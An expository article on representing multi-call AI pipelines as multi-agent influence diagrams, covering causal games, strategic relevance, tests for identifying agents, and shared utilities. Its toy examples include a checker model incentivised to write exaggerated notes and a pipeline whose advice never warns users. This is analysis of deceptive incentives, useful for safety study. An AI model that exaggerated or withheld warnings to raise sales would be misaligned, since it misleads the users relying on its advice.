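# Modeling multi-call AI pipelines as multi-agent influence diagrams

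## What is a multi-agent influence diagram?

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a directed graph that represents a game between several players. Its nodes stand for chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. Its arrows show which of these depend on which, and what each player observes before deciding. Koller and Milch (2003) introduced the format in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* as a compact way to write down and solve large games. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, list later uses that range from designing safe and fair AI systems to studying deception.

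Many AI products now answer a request with a pipeline of several model calls, each of which is one run of a model on one input, producing one output. The pipeline may also include tools, such as a search engine, and it has an orchestrator, the program or model that decides which calls run, in what order and on what input. Drawing a pipeline as a MAID requires stating which of these parts make decisions, for whose benefit and with what information. This is often hard to decide. For example, two calls to the same model could be one player or two, and the choice can change which incentives the diagram implies, including any incentive to deceive.

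### One model call

The smallest case has a single call and no second player. In this invented example, an online shop's assistant tells customers whether a product suits their needs. One model call reads the product's record, which shows whether the product suits the customer, and either recommends the product or advises against it. Six products in ten are suitable. The call scores 1 for recommending a suitable product and −2 for recommending an unsuitable one, since a return costs the shop more than a sale brings in. Advising against a product scores 0.

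The influence diagram for this case has three nodes. Suitability (S) is a chance node, conventionally drawn as a circle, and takes its two values with fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Advice (A) is a decision node, drawn as a square, and has no probabilities until a player chooses them. The score (U) is a utility node, drawn as a diamond, whose value the player tries to maximize. Arrows run from S and A to U because the score depends on both.

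Another arrow, from S to A, has a different meaning. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the player observes when making that decision. Without this link, the diagram would describe a call that answers before reading the record.

The player chooses a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action for each thing the player might observe. "Recommend if suitable, otherwise advise against" is a decision rule in which every probability is 0 or 1. Once the rule is fixed, the decision node behaves like a chance node, and the diagram becomes a Bayesian network. The probability of any combination of values is then the product of the probabilities of each node's value given the values of its parents, which are the nodes whose arrows point into it. These probabilities can be used to calculate a rule's average score. The rule above scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on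 average, recommending everything scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and recommending nothing scores 0.

### A second player

Now suppose the shop splits the work between two calls. The first, the checker, reads the record and writes a note, N, which is either positive or negative. The orchestrator, here a short script, passes the note to the second call, the writer, which answers the customer without seeing the record. The writer is scored as before, but the checker was tuned to raise sales and scores 1 for every recommendation the customer receives.

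| Product | Advice | Writer's utility | Checker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Recommend | 1 | 1 |
| Unsuitable | Recommend | −2 | 1 |
| Either | Advise against | 0 | 0 |

The MAID for this pipeline has five nodes: S, N, A and one utility node for each player. Information links run from S to N and from N to A. The writer's utility node has S and A as parents, and the checker's has only A. Diagrams usually use color to show which player each decision or utility node belongs to. The script needs no node because it does the same thing every time.

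All the decision rules of one player together make up its policy, and a policy for every player makes a policy profile, written π. A profile completes the Bayesian network, so it also fixes what each player can expect to earn. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, write the expected utility of player *i* as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U^i] = \sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}^i} \sum_{u} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(U = u)\cdot u$$

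where **U**^i is the set of that player's utility nodes, *u* runs over the values each node can take, and Pr^π gives the probabilities in the completed network. A policy is a best response if no other policy would earn its player more while everyone else's policy stays as it is. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player is playing a best response.

In every Nash equilibrium of the shop game, the writer recommends nothing and both players earn 0. Suppose the writer recommends more often after a positive note than after a negative one. The checker's best response is then to write positive notes about everything. These notes carry no information, and a writer that acts on them earns −0.2 on average, so it would do better to stop recommending. The same reasoning applies if the writer recommends more often after negative notes. A writer that ignores the notes also loses by recommending.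 If the checker wrote honest notes and the writer trusted them, each would earn 0.6, but the checker could then gain by exaggerating.

### Causal games and mechanism nodes

The arrows in a plain MAID need only describe which variables are statistically dependent. To predict the effect of changing a variable, we need arrows that represent causes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) defines a causal game as a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever policies the players choose. In a causal Bayesian network, forcing a variable to a value cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves the other variables' mechanisms unchanged.

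Observing a value and forcing it can lead to different conclusions. If the checker is honest, a positive note means that the product is certainly suitable, but if an engineer overwrites the note with "positive", the chance that the product is suitable is still 0.6. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) give an example from military deterrence in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*. In one equilibrium, a country sends an explicit threat only when its forces are strong, and its expected utility when it does so is 1. If its allies make it send the threat regardless of its strength, its expected utility drops to 0.

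Games raise a further difficulty, because players may adapt to a change, and whether they can depends on when it happens. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right, but slips on ice and ends up going the wrong way one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone reduces the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, a mouse that learns of this before settling on a decision rule goes left and still has a 0.7 chance of finding the cheese. If the mouse has already settled on its rule, it keeps going right and its chance falls to 0.3.

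Hammond and colleagues build this difference into the graph by giving every node an extra parent, called a mechanism node, which represents how the node's value is determined. The mechanism is a table of probabilities for a chance or utility node, and the decision rule for a decision node. Arrows between mechanism nodes show adaptation, such as the arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. A change made before players choose their policies is an intervention on a mechanism node, and its effects can travel along these arrows. A change made afterwards is an intervention on an ordinary variable and leaves the decision rules unchanged.

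In the shop example, the effect of a change depends on whether it comes before or after the players choose their policies. Suppose the shop drops its worst suppliers, so that eight products in ten are suitable. Recommending blindly then gives the writer an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. If the players know this when they choose their policies, the writer recommends everything in every equilibrium, and the checker's utility rises from 0 to 1. If the change comes after they have chosen, the writer continues to recommend nothing, and both players' utilities stay at 0.

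Hammond and colleagues illustrate a similar contrast with a job market in which a firm's automated hiring system observes whether a worker went to university but not whether the worker is lazy. Half of all workers are hard-working. A job adds 5 to a worker's utility, and university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker or 2 for a lazy one. If the worker is forced to attend university after the hiring system has fixed its rule, the worker's expected utility may be as low as −3/2 or as high as 7/2, depending on which equilibrium the worker and the firm were in. If instead a lottery, known in advance, sends half of all workers to university, the firm can't infer anything about temperament from a degree. Its best response is then to hire everyone, which gives the worker an expected utility of 17/4.

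Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of the game as played repeatedly. A change to a mechanism persists through every round, so the player can learn from it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects a single round, after the player has finished learning. In a pipeline, a change to a mechanism resembles a change that developers make before they retrain the models, and a change to an ordinary variable resembles a fault that occurs when the models are already in use. Real cases can be mixed, since a developer might retrain the writer after a change but not the checker. Mishra and colleagues extended the theory to cover such cases, so that each player can respond to only the interventions it knows about.

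### When one decision rule matters to another

The best rule for a decision may depend on some mechanism nodes and not others. For example, the writer's best rule depends on the checker's rule. If the checker's notes are honest, the writer should trust them, and if they are always positive, the writer should recommend nothing. This dependence is called strategic relevance. In an earlier version of their paper with the same title, Koller and Milch (2001) say that a decision D relies on another decision D′ if changing only the rule at D′ can stop some rule at D from being optimal.

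Checking this by trying out numbers would be tedious, and Koller and Milch found a test that needs only the graph. They call it s-reachability. To find out whether D relies on D′, add a dummy parent to D′, which stands for its decision rule. Then look for an active path from the dummy to a utility node that belongs to D's owner and lies downstream of D, taking as observed D itself and everything with an information link into D. A path is active if influence can pass through each node along it:

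- Where the path runs straight through a node, or two arrows fork out from it, influence passes unless that node is observed.
- Where two arrows meet head to head at a node, influence passes only if that node, or something downstream of it, is observed.

The second rule reflects the fact that two independent causes of the same effect become informative about each other once someone sees the effect.

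Apply the test to the writer. The observed nodes are A and N. From the dummy, one path goes to N, back up to S and down to the writer's utility:

dummy → N ← S → writer's utility

Two arrows meet at N, and the writer observes N, so influence passes through it. S is a fork that the writer does not observe, so influence passes there too. The path is therefore active, and the checker's rule is relevant to the writer's. What the writer can infer about the product from the note depends on how the checker writes notes. Koller and Milch give a card game with the same structure, in which one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet.

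Adding an information link from S to the writer would change this result. The writer would then read the record as well, so S would be an observed node and would block the path. With no other path active, the writer could choose its best rule without knowing anything about how the checker behaves.

In the original pipeline the checker also relies on the writer, since a path runs straight from a dummy parent of A through A to the checker's utility. But reliance need not be mutual. In Koller and Milch's main example, Alice considers poisoning her neighbor Bob's tree because it blocks her view, and Bob can call a tree doctor if the tree looks sick. Alice needs to know Bob's rule to decide whether to use the poison, but Bob doesn't need to know hers, because he can see the state of the tree and its cause doesn't affect his choice.

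If the test finds no active path, no game with that graph has reliance. An active path shows that at least one game with that graph has reliance, though particular numbers may cancel it out in others.

Koller and Milch used relevance graphs to save computation. A relevance graph records which decisions rely on which, so a solver can use it to break a large game into smaller ones. They tested the method on a game in which landowners along a new road decide what to build. With four plots and three kinds of building, the standard table of payoffs would need about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries, yet their method solved a version with 34 plots in about 80 minutes. More recently, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relevance graphs to compare ways of steering a group of learning agents, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*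 (2026) applies the same relevance test to models with a single agent. Hammond and colleagues extended relevance from decision rules to all mechanism nodes.

### Two ways of merging

The split model treats the checker and the writer as separate players. A merged model treats several components as a single player with one utility. There are two ways to build a merged model.

Relabelling gives existing decision nodes a single owner and leaves the graph and payoffs unchanged. In the shop example, the note, the advice and both utility nodes would all belong to one player, "the assistant". A player's utility is the sum of its utility nodes, so the assistant gets 2 for recommending a suitable product, −1 for recommending an unsuitable one and 0 for advising against. Its best policy is to write itself honest notes and act on them, which gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The relabelled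 model therefore predicts that the shop recommends exactly the suitable products, whereas the split model predicts that it never recommends anything. Kenton and colleagues assign owners this way in the last step of a method for finding agents by experiment. They give decisions linked to a common utility the same color and leave the arrows between variables as they were.

Collapsing replaces several nodes with one coarser node. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines this formally. Each node of the coarse graph corresponds to a set of nodes in the detailed one, no two of these sets overlap, and a mapping translates the detailed values into coarse ones. Some detailed nodes may be dropped. In one of the paper's examples, a player is absent from the coarse graph, and in another, a thousand voters become five countries. In the shop, a single decision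 node, the answer, would replace the note and the advice. Since the checker reads the record, an information link would run from S to the answer. The result is the one-call diagram with new payoffs, and its best rule also earns 1.2.

The two merged models agree on that figure, but they differ if a fault in the orchestrator leaves every note blank and the assistant can adapt to it. In the relabelled graph, the assistant then has no information about the product, so the best it can do is recommend everything, which earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. The collapsed graph has no note to blank out, so its figure incorrectly stays at 1.2.

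By relabelling, the modeler assumes that both decisions serve one utility. By collapsing, the modeler also assumes that whatever the checker learned from the record reaches the answer. Two calls can easily share a goal even though some of what the checker learned never reaches the answer.

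## Which parts of a pipeline make decisions?

Both ways of merging start from a diagram in which some nodes are already marked as decisions. Modelers usually just assume which nodes these are. Kenton and colleagues devised a test for identifying them, because a mistake can undermine a safety analysis built on the diagram. In a pipeline, the question of whether something is a decision arises for every part, since a model call, a search tool and a short script can all produce text that the next part reads.

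### A pipeline with a user at the end

In another invented pipeline, a user acts on the pipeline's advice. Eight products in ten are sound and the rest are faulty. A lookup tool fetches the product's test report, which always shows correctly whether the product is sound. One model call, the reader, sees the report and writes a note, either "clear" or "warning". A script passes the note to a second call, the writer, which sees only the note and advises the user whether to buy. The user sees only the advice. The operator, the company that runs the pipeline, earns 1 for every purchase.

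| Product | User's choice | User's payoff | Operator's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Buy | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty | Buy | −1 | 1 |
| Either | Don't buy | 0 | 0 |

The diagram has seven nodes. Soundness (S), the report (R), the note (N), the advice (A) and the purchase (B) form a chain, S → R → N → A → B. The user's payoff depends on S and B, and the operator's earnings depend only on B.

If the reader writes "warning" for exactly the faulty products and the writer passes the warning on, a user who follows the advice gets 0.8 on average, and so does the operator. If the advice is always to buy, the user still does best by buying, since buying gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average and not buying gives 0. The operator then gets 1. Advice that never warns lowers the user's average payoff by 0.2 and raises the operator's by 0.2.

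The table gives what the user and the operator receive. It leaves open what the reader and the writer pursue, if they pursue anything.

### Systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

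The writer could be like the firm or like the rock. Suppose it always advises buying. A fixed line of text reading "buy" would produce the same output and earn the operator the same 1 per product, so nobody could tell the two apart from a log of past advice. They differ only in what they would do after a change. If a fault in the web page showed users the opposite of the writer's advice, a writer that pursued purchases and could learn of the fault would start advising against every product, while the fixed text would still read "buy".

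This is also why Kenton and colleagues prefer their definition to an earlier one by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which called a system an agent if referring to a goal makes the description of its behavior shorter. The description of a choice between two actions is already too short to compress much, and the rock would count as an agent under the earlier definition. Both problems arise for a writer that can only advise for or against.

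Without the requirement to adapt, anything could count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything perfectly maximizes a constant utility, because no action scores better than any other. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior, given the same observations, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A writer that would give the same advice however the reader, the user and the payoffs changed is at best a trivial agent.

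### Finding decisions by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure. Their Algorithm 1 uses experiments to build a causal graph that includes the mechanism nodes, and Algorithm 2 uses that graph to identify the decisions and utilities. The graph for the product pipeline has 14 nodes, one for each of the seven variables and one for each variable's mechanism.

To test for an arrow from node A to node B, the experimenter intervenes on every node except B, varying A while holding the others fixed, and checks whether B responds. If B responds under at least one setting of the other nodes, the experimenter draws the arrow. With 14 nodes, there are 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other twelve nodes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that faster methods exist.

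An experiment can miss an arrow between mechanisms if it tries too few settings of the other mechanisms. One example is the arrow to the user's decision rule from the mechanism for soundness, which is the share of sound products. When the note and the advice are honest, the user should follow the advice whether that share is 0.8 or 0.3, so the experiment does not detect the arrow. If the experimenter instead fixes the writer so that it always advises buying, the user buys when the share is 0.8 but not when it is 0.3, because buying would then bring 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. This change in the user's decision reveals the arrow.

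To pick out the mechanism edges, the algorithm sorts the arrows found in the experiments into three groups: arrows between ordinary variables, one arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows between mechanisms, which are the mechanism edges. If any arrow falls outside these groups, the chosen variables do not fit the format and the algorithm stops with an error.

**Cut off downstream effects.** A mechanism edge shows that something responds without showing what the response is for. The user responds to the share of sound products, for instance, but only because soundness affects the payoff. To separate goals from means, the experimenter changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its parents. Kenton and colleagues call the edge from W's mechanism to V's mechanism *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

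- V's mechanism still responds to W's after the experimenter has cut W off from its children, so W matters for its own sake.
- V's mechanism no longer responds after the experimenter has cut V off from its children, so V was adapting for the sake of its effects.

The edge from the user's payoff to the user's decision rule meets both conditions. It meets the first because the payoff has no children, so there is nothing to cut. It meets the second because, if the user receives a fixed amount whether or not they buy and the operator's earnings are also fixed, raising the user's amount from 0 to 5 gives the user no reason to choose differently. The edge from soundness fails the first condition, because if the payoff and the report no longer depend on soundness, the user has no reason to care how many products are sound.

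Algorithm 2 then marks a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. In the product pipeline, the purchase is a decision and the user's payoff is a utility.

The operator's earnings are a utility only if some part of the pipeline adapts to them. Suppose the operator trains the writer on purchases. An experimenter holds fixed the reader's rule and the behavior of a user who follows advice, changes the earnings so that each purchase costs the operator 1, and retrains the writer. The writer's best rule changes from always advising the user to buy to always advising against it. This gives a terminal edge from the earnings to the advice, so the advice is a decision and the earnings are its utility. If no component would adapt this way, the earnings are an ordinary chance node.

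Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions, two of which are hard for a pipeline to meet. First, every agent must respond optimally to every combination of interventions, so a writer whose retraining got stuck would be mistaken for a script. Second, the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way, which is feasible in a simulation but hardly with live customers. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also mark other variables as decisions.

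Few engineers will run all 182 comparisons. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the experiments can also be thought experiments, which is probably how engineers will mostly use them for a pipeline. An engineer often knows whether a component would have been different if the company had rewarded something else.

### Five versions of the writer

The fault that reverses the advice on the page is useful for a thought experiment with five versions of the writer. All five are built to help users buy sound products, and we assume that users keep following what the page shows them.

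| Version of the writer | Would it reverse its advice by itself? | Would it if its makers or its training could respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script that turns "clear" into "buy" | No | Yes, developers would rewrite it |
| Lookup tool with a stored answer for each note | No | Yes, developers would change the entries |
| Frozen model that never hears of the fault | No | Yes, after retraining |
| Model that reads about the fault in its prompt | Probably, if it is capable enough | Yes |
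| Model still in training on a reward | Yes, after enough rounds | Yes |

The script and the lookup tool resemble the thermostat that Kenton and colleagues discuss. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before and make things worse. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. By that reasoning, almost anything designed for a purpose is part of an agent, including the script that passes on the note. For most questions about a pipeline, it is more useful to leave the developers out and draw scripts and lookups as chance nodes, or to omit them where they do the same thing every time.

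Leaving out the creation process loses more when the model is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy learned by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, is generally not an agent once training has ended, although the system that includes the training process is.

A small example in the paper's appendix shows where the difference comes from. A learner repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward, and its second-round policy depends on its first choice and reward. In the full graph, the reward's mechanism influences that policy through the recorded reward. If the first round's choice and reward are removed from the graph, this influence becomes a direct arrow. Merging the two rounds' mechanisms then leaves a one-round graph with an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the decision rule. That arrow summarizes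 the training loop. Once the operator freezes the weights, rewards can no longer change the decision rule, so the arrow disappears.

A frozen writer can therefore act in every recorded case as though it were trying to increase sales and still fail the test. Whether to include its training depends on what the modeler wants to predict. A chance node with probabilities known from the writer's past outputs is enough to predict the effects of tonight's page fault, but predicting the effects of a new reward scheme after the next training run requires a decision node.

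Language models complicate this, because they can respond to a change described to them even when their weights are fixed. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the causal definition under the name "functional agency" and treat it as a matter of degree. On their scale, a thermostat does not adapt, a language model adapts to its context, a robotic gripper can update the parameters of its policy, and a human can also rethink how to learn. If the orchestrator adds a line to a frozen writer's prompt explaining that the page reverses all advice, a capable writer may well reverse its answers. An engineer can test this in minutes without retraining the model.

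Whether the writer's decision rule has changed in that case depends on the diagram. If the diagram has a node for the notice, with an information link to the advice, the writer has one rule that covers requests with and without the notice. If it has no such node, the same behavior counts as a change of rule. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a policy mapping each state to an action looks adaptive or fixed depending on which changes in behavior one counts. For a pipeline, a reasonable convention is to draw the notice as a node if it varies from one request to the next. If it stays in the prompt for a whole deployment, it is better to treat it as the way the model learns of a changed mechanism.

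### How the choice of variables changes the answer

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test depends on which variables the modeler includes. The variables in their example are a designer's blueprint, the thermometer made from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if temperature had a different scale. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeler leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint remains the decision and the thermometer becomes the utility.

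Similarly, giving a prompt its own node can change which part of a pipeline is the decision. Suppose the writer is a frozen model that receives no information about changes in user behavior, and an engineer writes its prompt. If the prompt has its own node, with an arrow to the advice, then the prompt is the decision and the advice is a chance node. This is because the engineer changes the prompt when users start behaving differently, while the model turns prompts and notes into advice exactly as before. Without a prompt node, the mechanism that produces the advice includes the engineer's choice of wording, so the mechanism adapts and the advice is the decision. Both graphs are accurate, but the larger one assigns the decision to the engineer, which is useful for identifying who could prevent bad advice.

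Abel and colleagues argue that this kind of relativity affects every part of the concept of agency: where the agent's boundary lies, and whether the agent is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then depend on the observer's perspective and not be an objective feature of a system. The paper instead proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest class.

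The objection may be a good argument about what agency is, but it matters less for drawing a pipeline. Once the modeler has fixed the variables and said whether retraining counts, whether the writer's rule responds to the operator's earnings is a matter of fact. The modeler still has to choose the variables well. Abel and colleagues leave open how to do that, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible guide.

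Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that matter in themselves or through which an agent exerts influence. They also recommend that no value of one variable logically rule out a value of another, and that there be a clear way to measure and to set each variable and its mechanism. An operator that rents its models from another company cannot fully meet the last condition. It can rewrite the prompts and swap one model for another, but it cannot rerun the training, so it can test only part of what made the writer behave as it does.

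### The graphs engineers already draw

Engineers have their own graphs of pipelines, which they use mainly to improve performance and trace faults. Their literature usually calls such a pipeline a compound AI system, which the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines as a system that tackles tasks with several interacting components. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) represent each component as a node and draw an arrow wherever one component's output becomes another's input. To simplify the notation, they treat every component as a model call and any other code as part of a neighboring call. This is harmless for their purpose, but the resulting graph doesn't distinguish scripts from models.

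*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) lets the arrows vary from request to request. It also gives each component a configuration, which may be a prompt, a choice of model, a set of weights or nothing. In a MAID of such a graph, a component with an empty configuration can usually be a chance node, because tuning cannot change it. A tunable configuration shows that a component could adapt, but not what it would adapt to.

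The nodes in these two kinds of graph are components, whereas the nodes in a MAID are variables. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, come closer to a MAID by drawing the input and every output as a node. The probability of everything the pipeline generates is then a product with one factor for each output. For the product pipeline, with *r* for the report, *n* for the note and *a* for the advice, it is

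$$p(n, a \mid r) = p_{\text{reader}}(n \mid r)\; p_{\text{writer}}(a \mid n)$$

These are the same factors that a MAID contains once each player has chosen a decision rule. The graph doesn't show which factors someone is free to choose, and it has no utilities.

Experiments on engineering graphs supply some of what Algorithm 1 needs. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) studied two production pipelines. In one, it compared a normal run with a deliberately changed run 3,183 times, where the change might be a different prompt for the call that rewrites the user's query. It also used logs of ordinary runs to measure how variation spreads. When the rewritten query differed between two runs, the probability that the retrieval stage's output also differed was higher by 0.994 than when the query was the same. That is about as strong as a dependence can get, but it isn't evidence of a goal, because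 an ordinary search index would show it too. The measurements concern arrows between ordinary variables, and identifying agents requires the arrows between mechanisms.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) treats a run as a sequence of model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory operations and branches. It allows five changes to a step: resampling its action, forcing an action, forcing an observation, altering the context and altering the policy. Only the last intervenes on a mechanism, as detecting an agent requires. But detection also requires waiting to see whether the other components' policies change in response, and the paper measures every effect against one recorded run.

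### Where utilities come from

A component's utility must be something the component adapts to, and one place to look for it is the prompt. Marom (2026), in *UtilityMax Prompting*, draws an influence diagram in which a model's answer is the only decision, then writes the utility into the prompt as a formula for the model to maximize. On a film recommendation task, this gave better results than instructions in ordinary language with all three models tested. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has the model construct a diagram of its task, with chance, decision and utility nodes, and revise it as it works. A written utility is still only a hypothesis about what the model will pursue. To test it on the product pipeline, an engineer could replace "maximize purchases" with "maximize the user's payoff" in the writer's prompt and check whether warnings begin to reach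 users.

Training is the other main source. If the operator rewards the reader for accurate notes and the writer for purchases, there are two utilities, each with a terminal edge to one decision rule. Separate rewards are simple to draw, but they can work against the pipeline as a whole. *PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline in which one call turns a word problem into a mathematical formulation and another writes code to solve it. A formulation can be correct and score well by itself, yet be so complicated that the code fails. To address this, the paper trains reward models on whether the final solution worked. These models score several candidates at each stage so that the pipeline can keep the best. The selection step therefore adapts to the final result, even if the calls that generate the candidates stay the same.

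Adaptation can happen even further from the models. Chen and colleagues only chose which model each component should call, leaving weights and prompts unchanged. In a test with models from 2024, the task was to find an entry in a table and solve the arithmetic problem in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right entry but wrongly ranked 10.9 below 10.11, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could do the arithmetic but picked the wrong entry. Assigning each model to the step it was good at gave perfect accuracy. On this evidence, the pipeline together with the selection procedure would pass the test for agency, but none of the models would on its own.

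Training a whole system on one reward is harder than training a single model. The components exchange text, so the usual method of passing error signals backward through a network does not work between them. Users also see only the final output. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. GPT-4 wrote the captions and the image generator DALL-E followed them accurately, but in one attempt the pictures showed no clear progression. On similar requests, a smaller language model paired with another image generator succeeded only 32% of the time. Nobody could have ranked the captions without knowing which pictures the image generator would produce from them.

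Their solution extends direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred of two outputs more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference copy of the model. For a pipeline, they use the probability of the whole run. The logarithm of the product above is the sum of a reader term and a writer term, so a single judgment about which of two runs gave the better advice adjusts both calls. In a MAID, that judgment corresponds to one utility node with terminal edges to both the note and the advice. The experimenter would have to freeze the writer and retrain only the reader to confirm the edge to the note.

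Wu and colleagues combine a reward for the whole system with a learned score for each component. To learn a component's score, they run the pipeline up to that point, sample two outputs, continue the run several times from each, and record which output led to the higher final reward on average. They then tune the component to raise its score, and keep the new version only if the final reward also improves on a small set of test cases. Across five systems, this method beat strong alternatives by an average of 11.92%. The number of utilities in such a pipeline again depends on the choice of variables. The final reward is the only utility unless the modeler includes the component scores, which are then utilities whose mechanisms change whenever another component does.

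Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges to a point at which no change to a single component would raise the final reward. Changing several components together could still raise it. Suppose the final reward in the product pipeline is the user's payoff, and the user follows the advice. If the reader always writes "clear" and the writer always advises buying, the reward is 0.6. Changing only the writer does not help because the notes contain no information, and changing only the reader does not help because the writer ignores the notes. Two calls that share this reward can therefore remain at 0.6, while one player choosing both decision rules would change both and get 0.8. The proof excludes exact ties like the reader's in this example, but its guarantee still covers only changes to one component at a time.

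## Do components with the same goal count as one agent?

A reader and a writer that share a reward can get stuck at a reward of 0.6 where one player would get 0.8, so it matters whether the diagram gives them one owner or two. Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 2 assigns owners after marking the decisions and utilities. It gives two nodes the same owner if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, regardless of the edges' direction.

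If the operator rewards the reader for accurate notes and the writer for purchases, the two terminal edges are not connected, so the pipeline has two players. If the operator trains both calls on purchases, both terminal edges start from the earnings, so the note and the advice belong to one player.

The rule gives sensible answers in two of Kenton and colleagues' own examples. In one, a learning system makes two moves in a row, and a human can override each. Both moves serve the same utility, so they get one owner. The other is an actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks an action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for that action, while the critic's utility depends on how accurate the prediction turns out to be. These utilities differ, so the actor and the critic get separate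 owners.

### A human and a robot under one owner

The proof that this rule works needs an assumption about the true game. If a line joins each decision to every utility of the same player that it can affect by a path avoiding that player's other utilities, each connected piece of the resulting graph must contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one player. Kenton and colleagues assume this because no experiment could show whether one agent or two made a pair of unrelated decisions. A model that did two unrelated jobs for two unrelated rewards would therefore count as two agents.

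The assumption fails when players share a utility. Kenton and colleagues show this with the assistance game, in which a robot helps a human. Only the human knows their own preferences, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. Each acts twice, and all four actions affect a single shared utility. Algorithm 1 draws the mechanism edges correctly, but Algorithm 2 then treats the human and the robot as one agent that makes all four decisions.

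The product pipeline has the same problem if the operator trains both calls on the user's payoff. The purchase already has a terminal edge from that payoff, so the algorithm assigns the reader, the writer and the user to one owner. This merged player would do equally well with a private code in which "buy" meant "don't buy", as long as all its parts used the code. But a real user would take the advice literally, buy only the faulty products and lose 0.2 on average.

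Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible repair, which they leave to future work. It uses a condition called sufficient recall, which holds when no player's own decision rules depend on one another in a circle. The reader and the writer would fail this condition if they were treated as a single player, because the reader needs to know the writer's rule to interpret the note, and the writer needs to know the reader's rule to predict what a note will achieve. A test based on sufficient recall would therefore count them as separate agents.

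If the writer also saw the test report, the circle would disappear, and the reader and the writer could have one owner. The repair would probably help with the assistance game too, since the robot cannot see what the human knows. But if the human and the robot could each see everything the other had seen and done, the condition would give no reason to separate them, even though one is a human and the other a robot.

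### Agreeing on the worse option

Even where a single owner seems natural, giving the components the same utility does not ensure that they make the best joint choice. Suppose two calls each write half of a product page, and each picks layout 1 or layout 0 without seeing the other's pick. Both calls score 10 if they both pick 1, 6 if they both pick 0, and 0 if their picks differ.

Suppose one call picks layout 1 with probability *p*. The other call then expects 10*p* from layout 1 and 6(1 − *p*) from layout 0. Layout 1 is better if *p* is above 0.375, and layout 0 is better if *p* is below it. The game has three equilibria:

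- Both calls always pick 1 and score 10.
- Both calls always pick 0 and score 6. A call that switched alone would score 0.
- Each call picks 1 with probability 0.375, which leaves the other indifferent. Either layout is then worth 10 × 0.375 = 3.75.

A single agent that chose both layouts would always get 10.

The third equilibrium is a poor forecast for trained components. If the second call picks layout 1 with probability *q*, the expected score is

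$$V(p, q) = 10pq + 6(1-p)(1-q)$$

At *p* = *q* = 0.375, this score rises if both probabilities increase or both decrease, and falls if one increases while the other decreases. The point is a saddle, so calls that learn from their scores would tend to move away from it. The equilibrium at 6 is more worrying, because any small change from it, by either call or both, lowers the score.

Algorithm 2 gives the two layouts one owner if both calls learn from a single score. If the operator instead keeps a separate score for each call, using the same formula for both, an experimenter can change one score without changing the other, so the algorithm finds two owners. The equilibria are the same in both cases. The ownership rule depends on how the operator has set up the rewards and doesn't predict which equilibrium the calls will reach.

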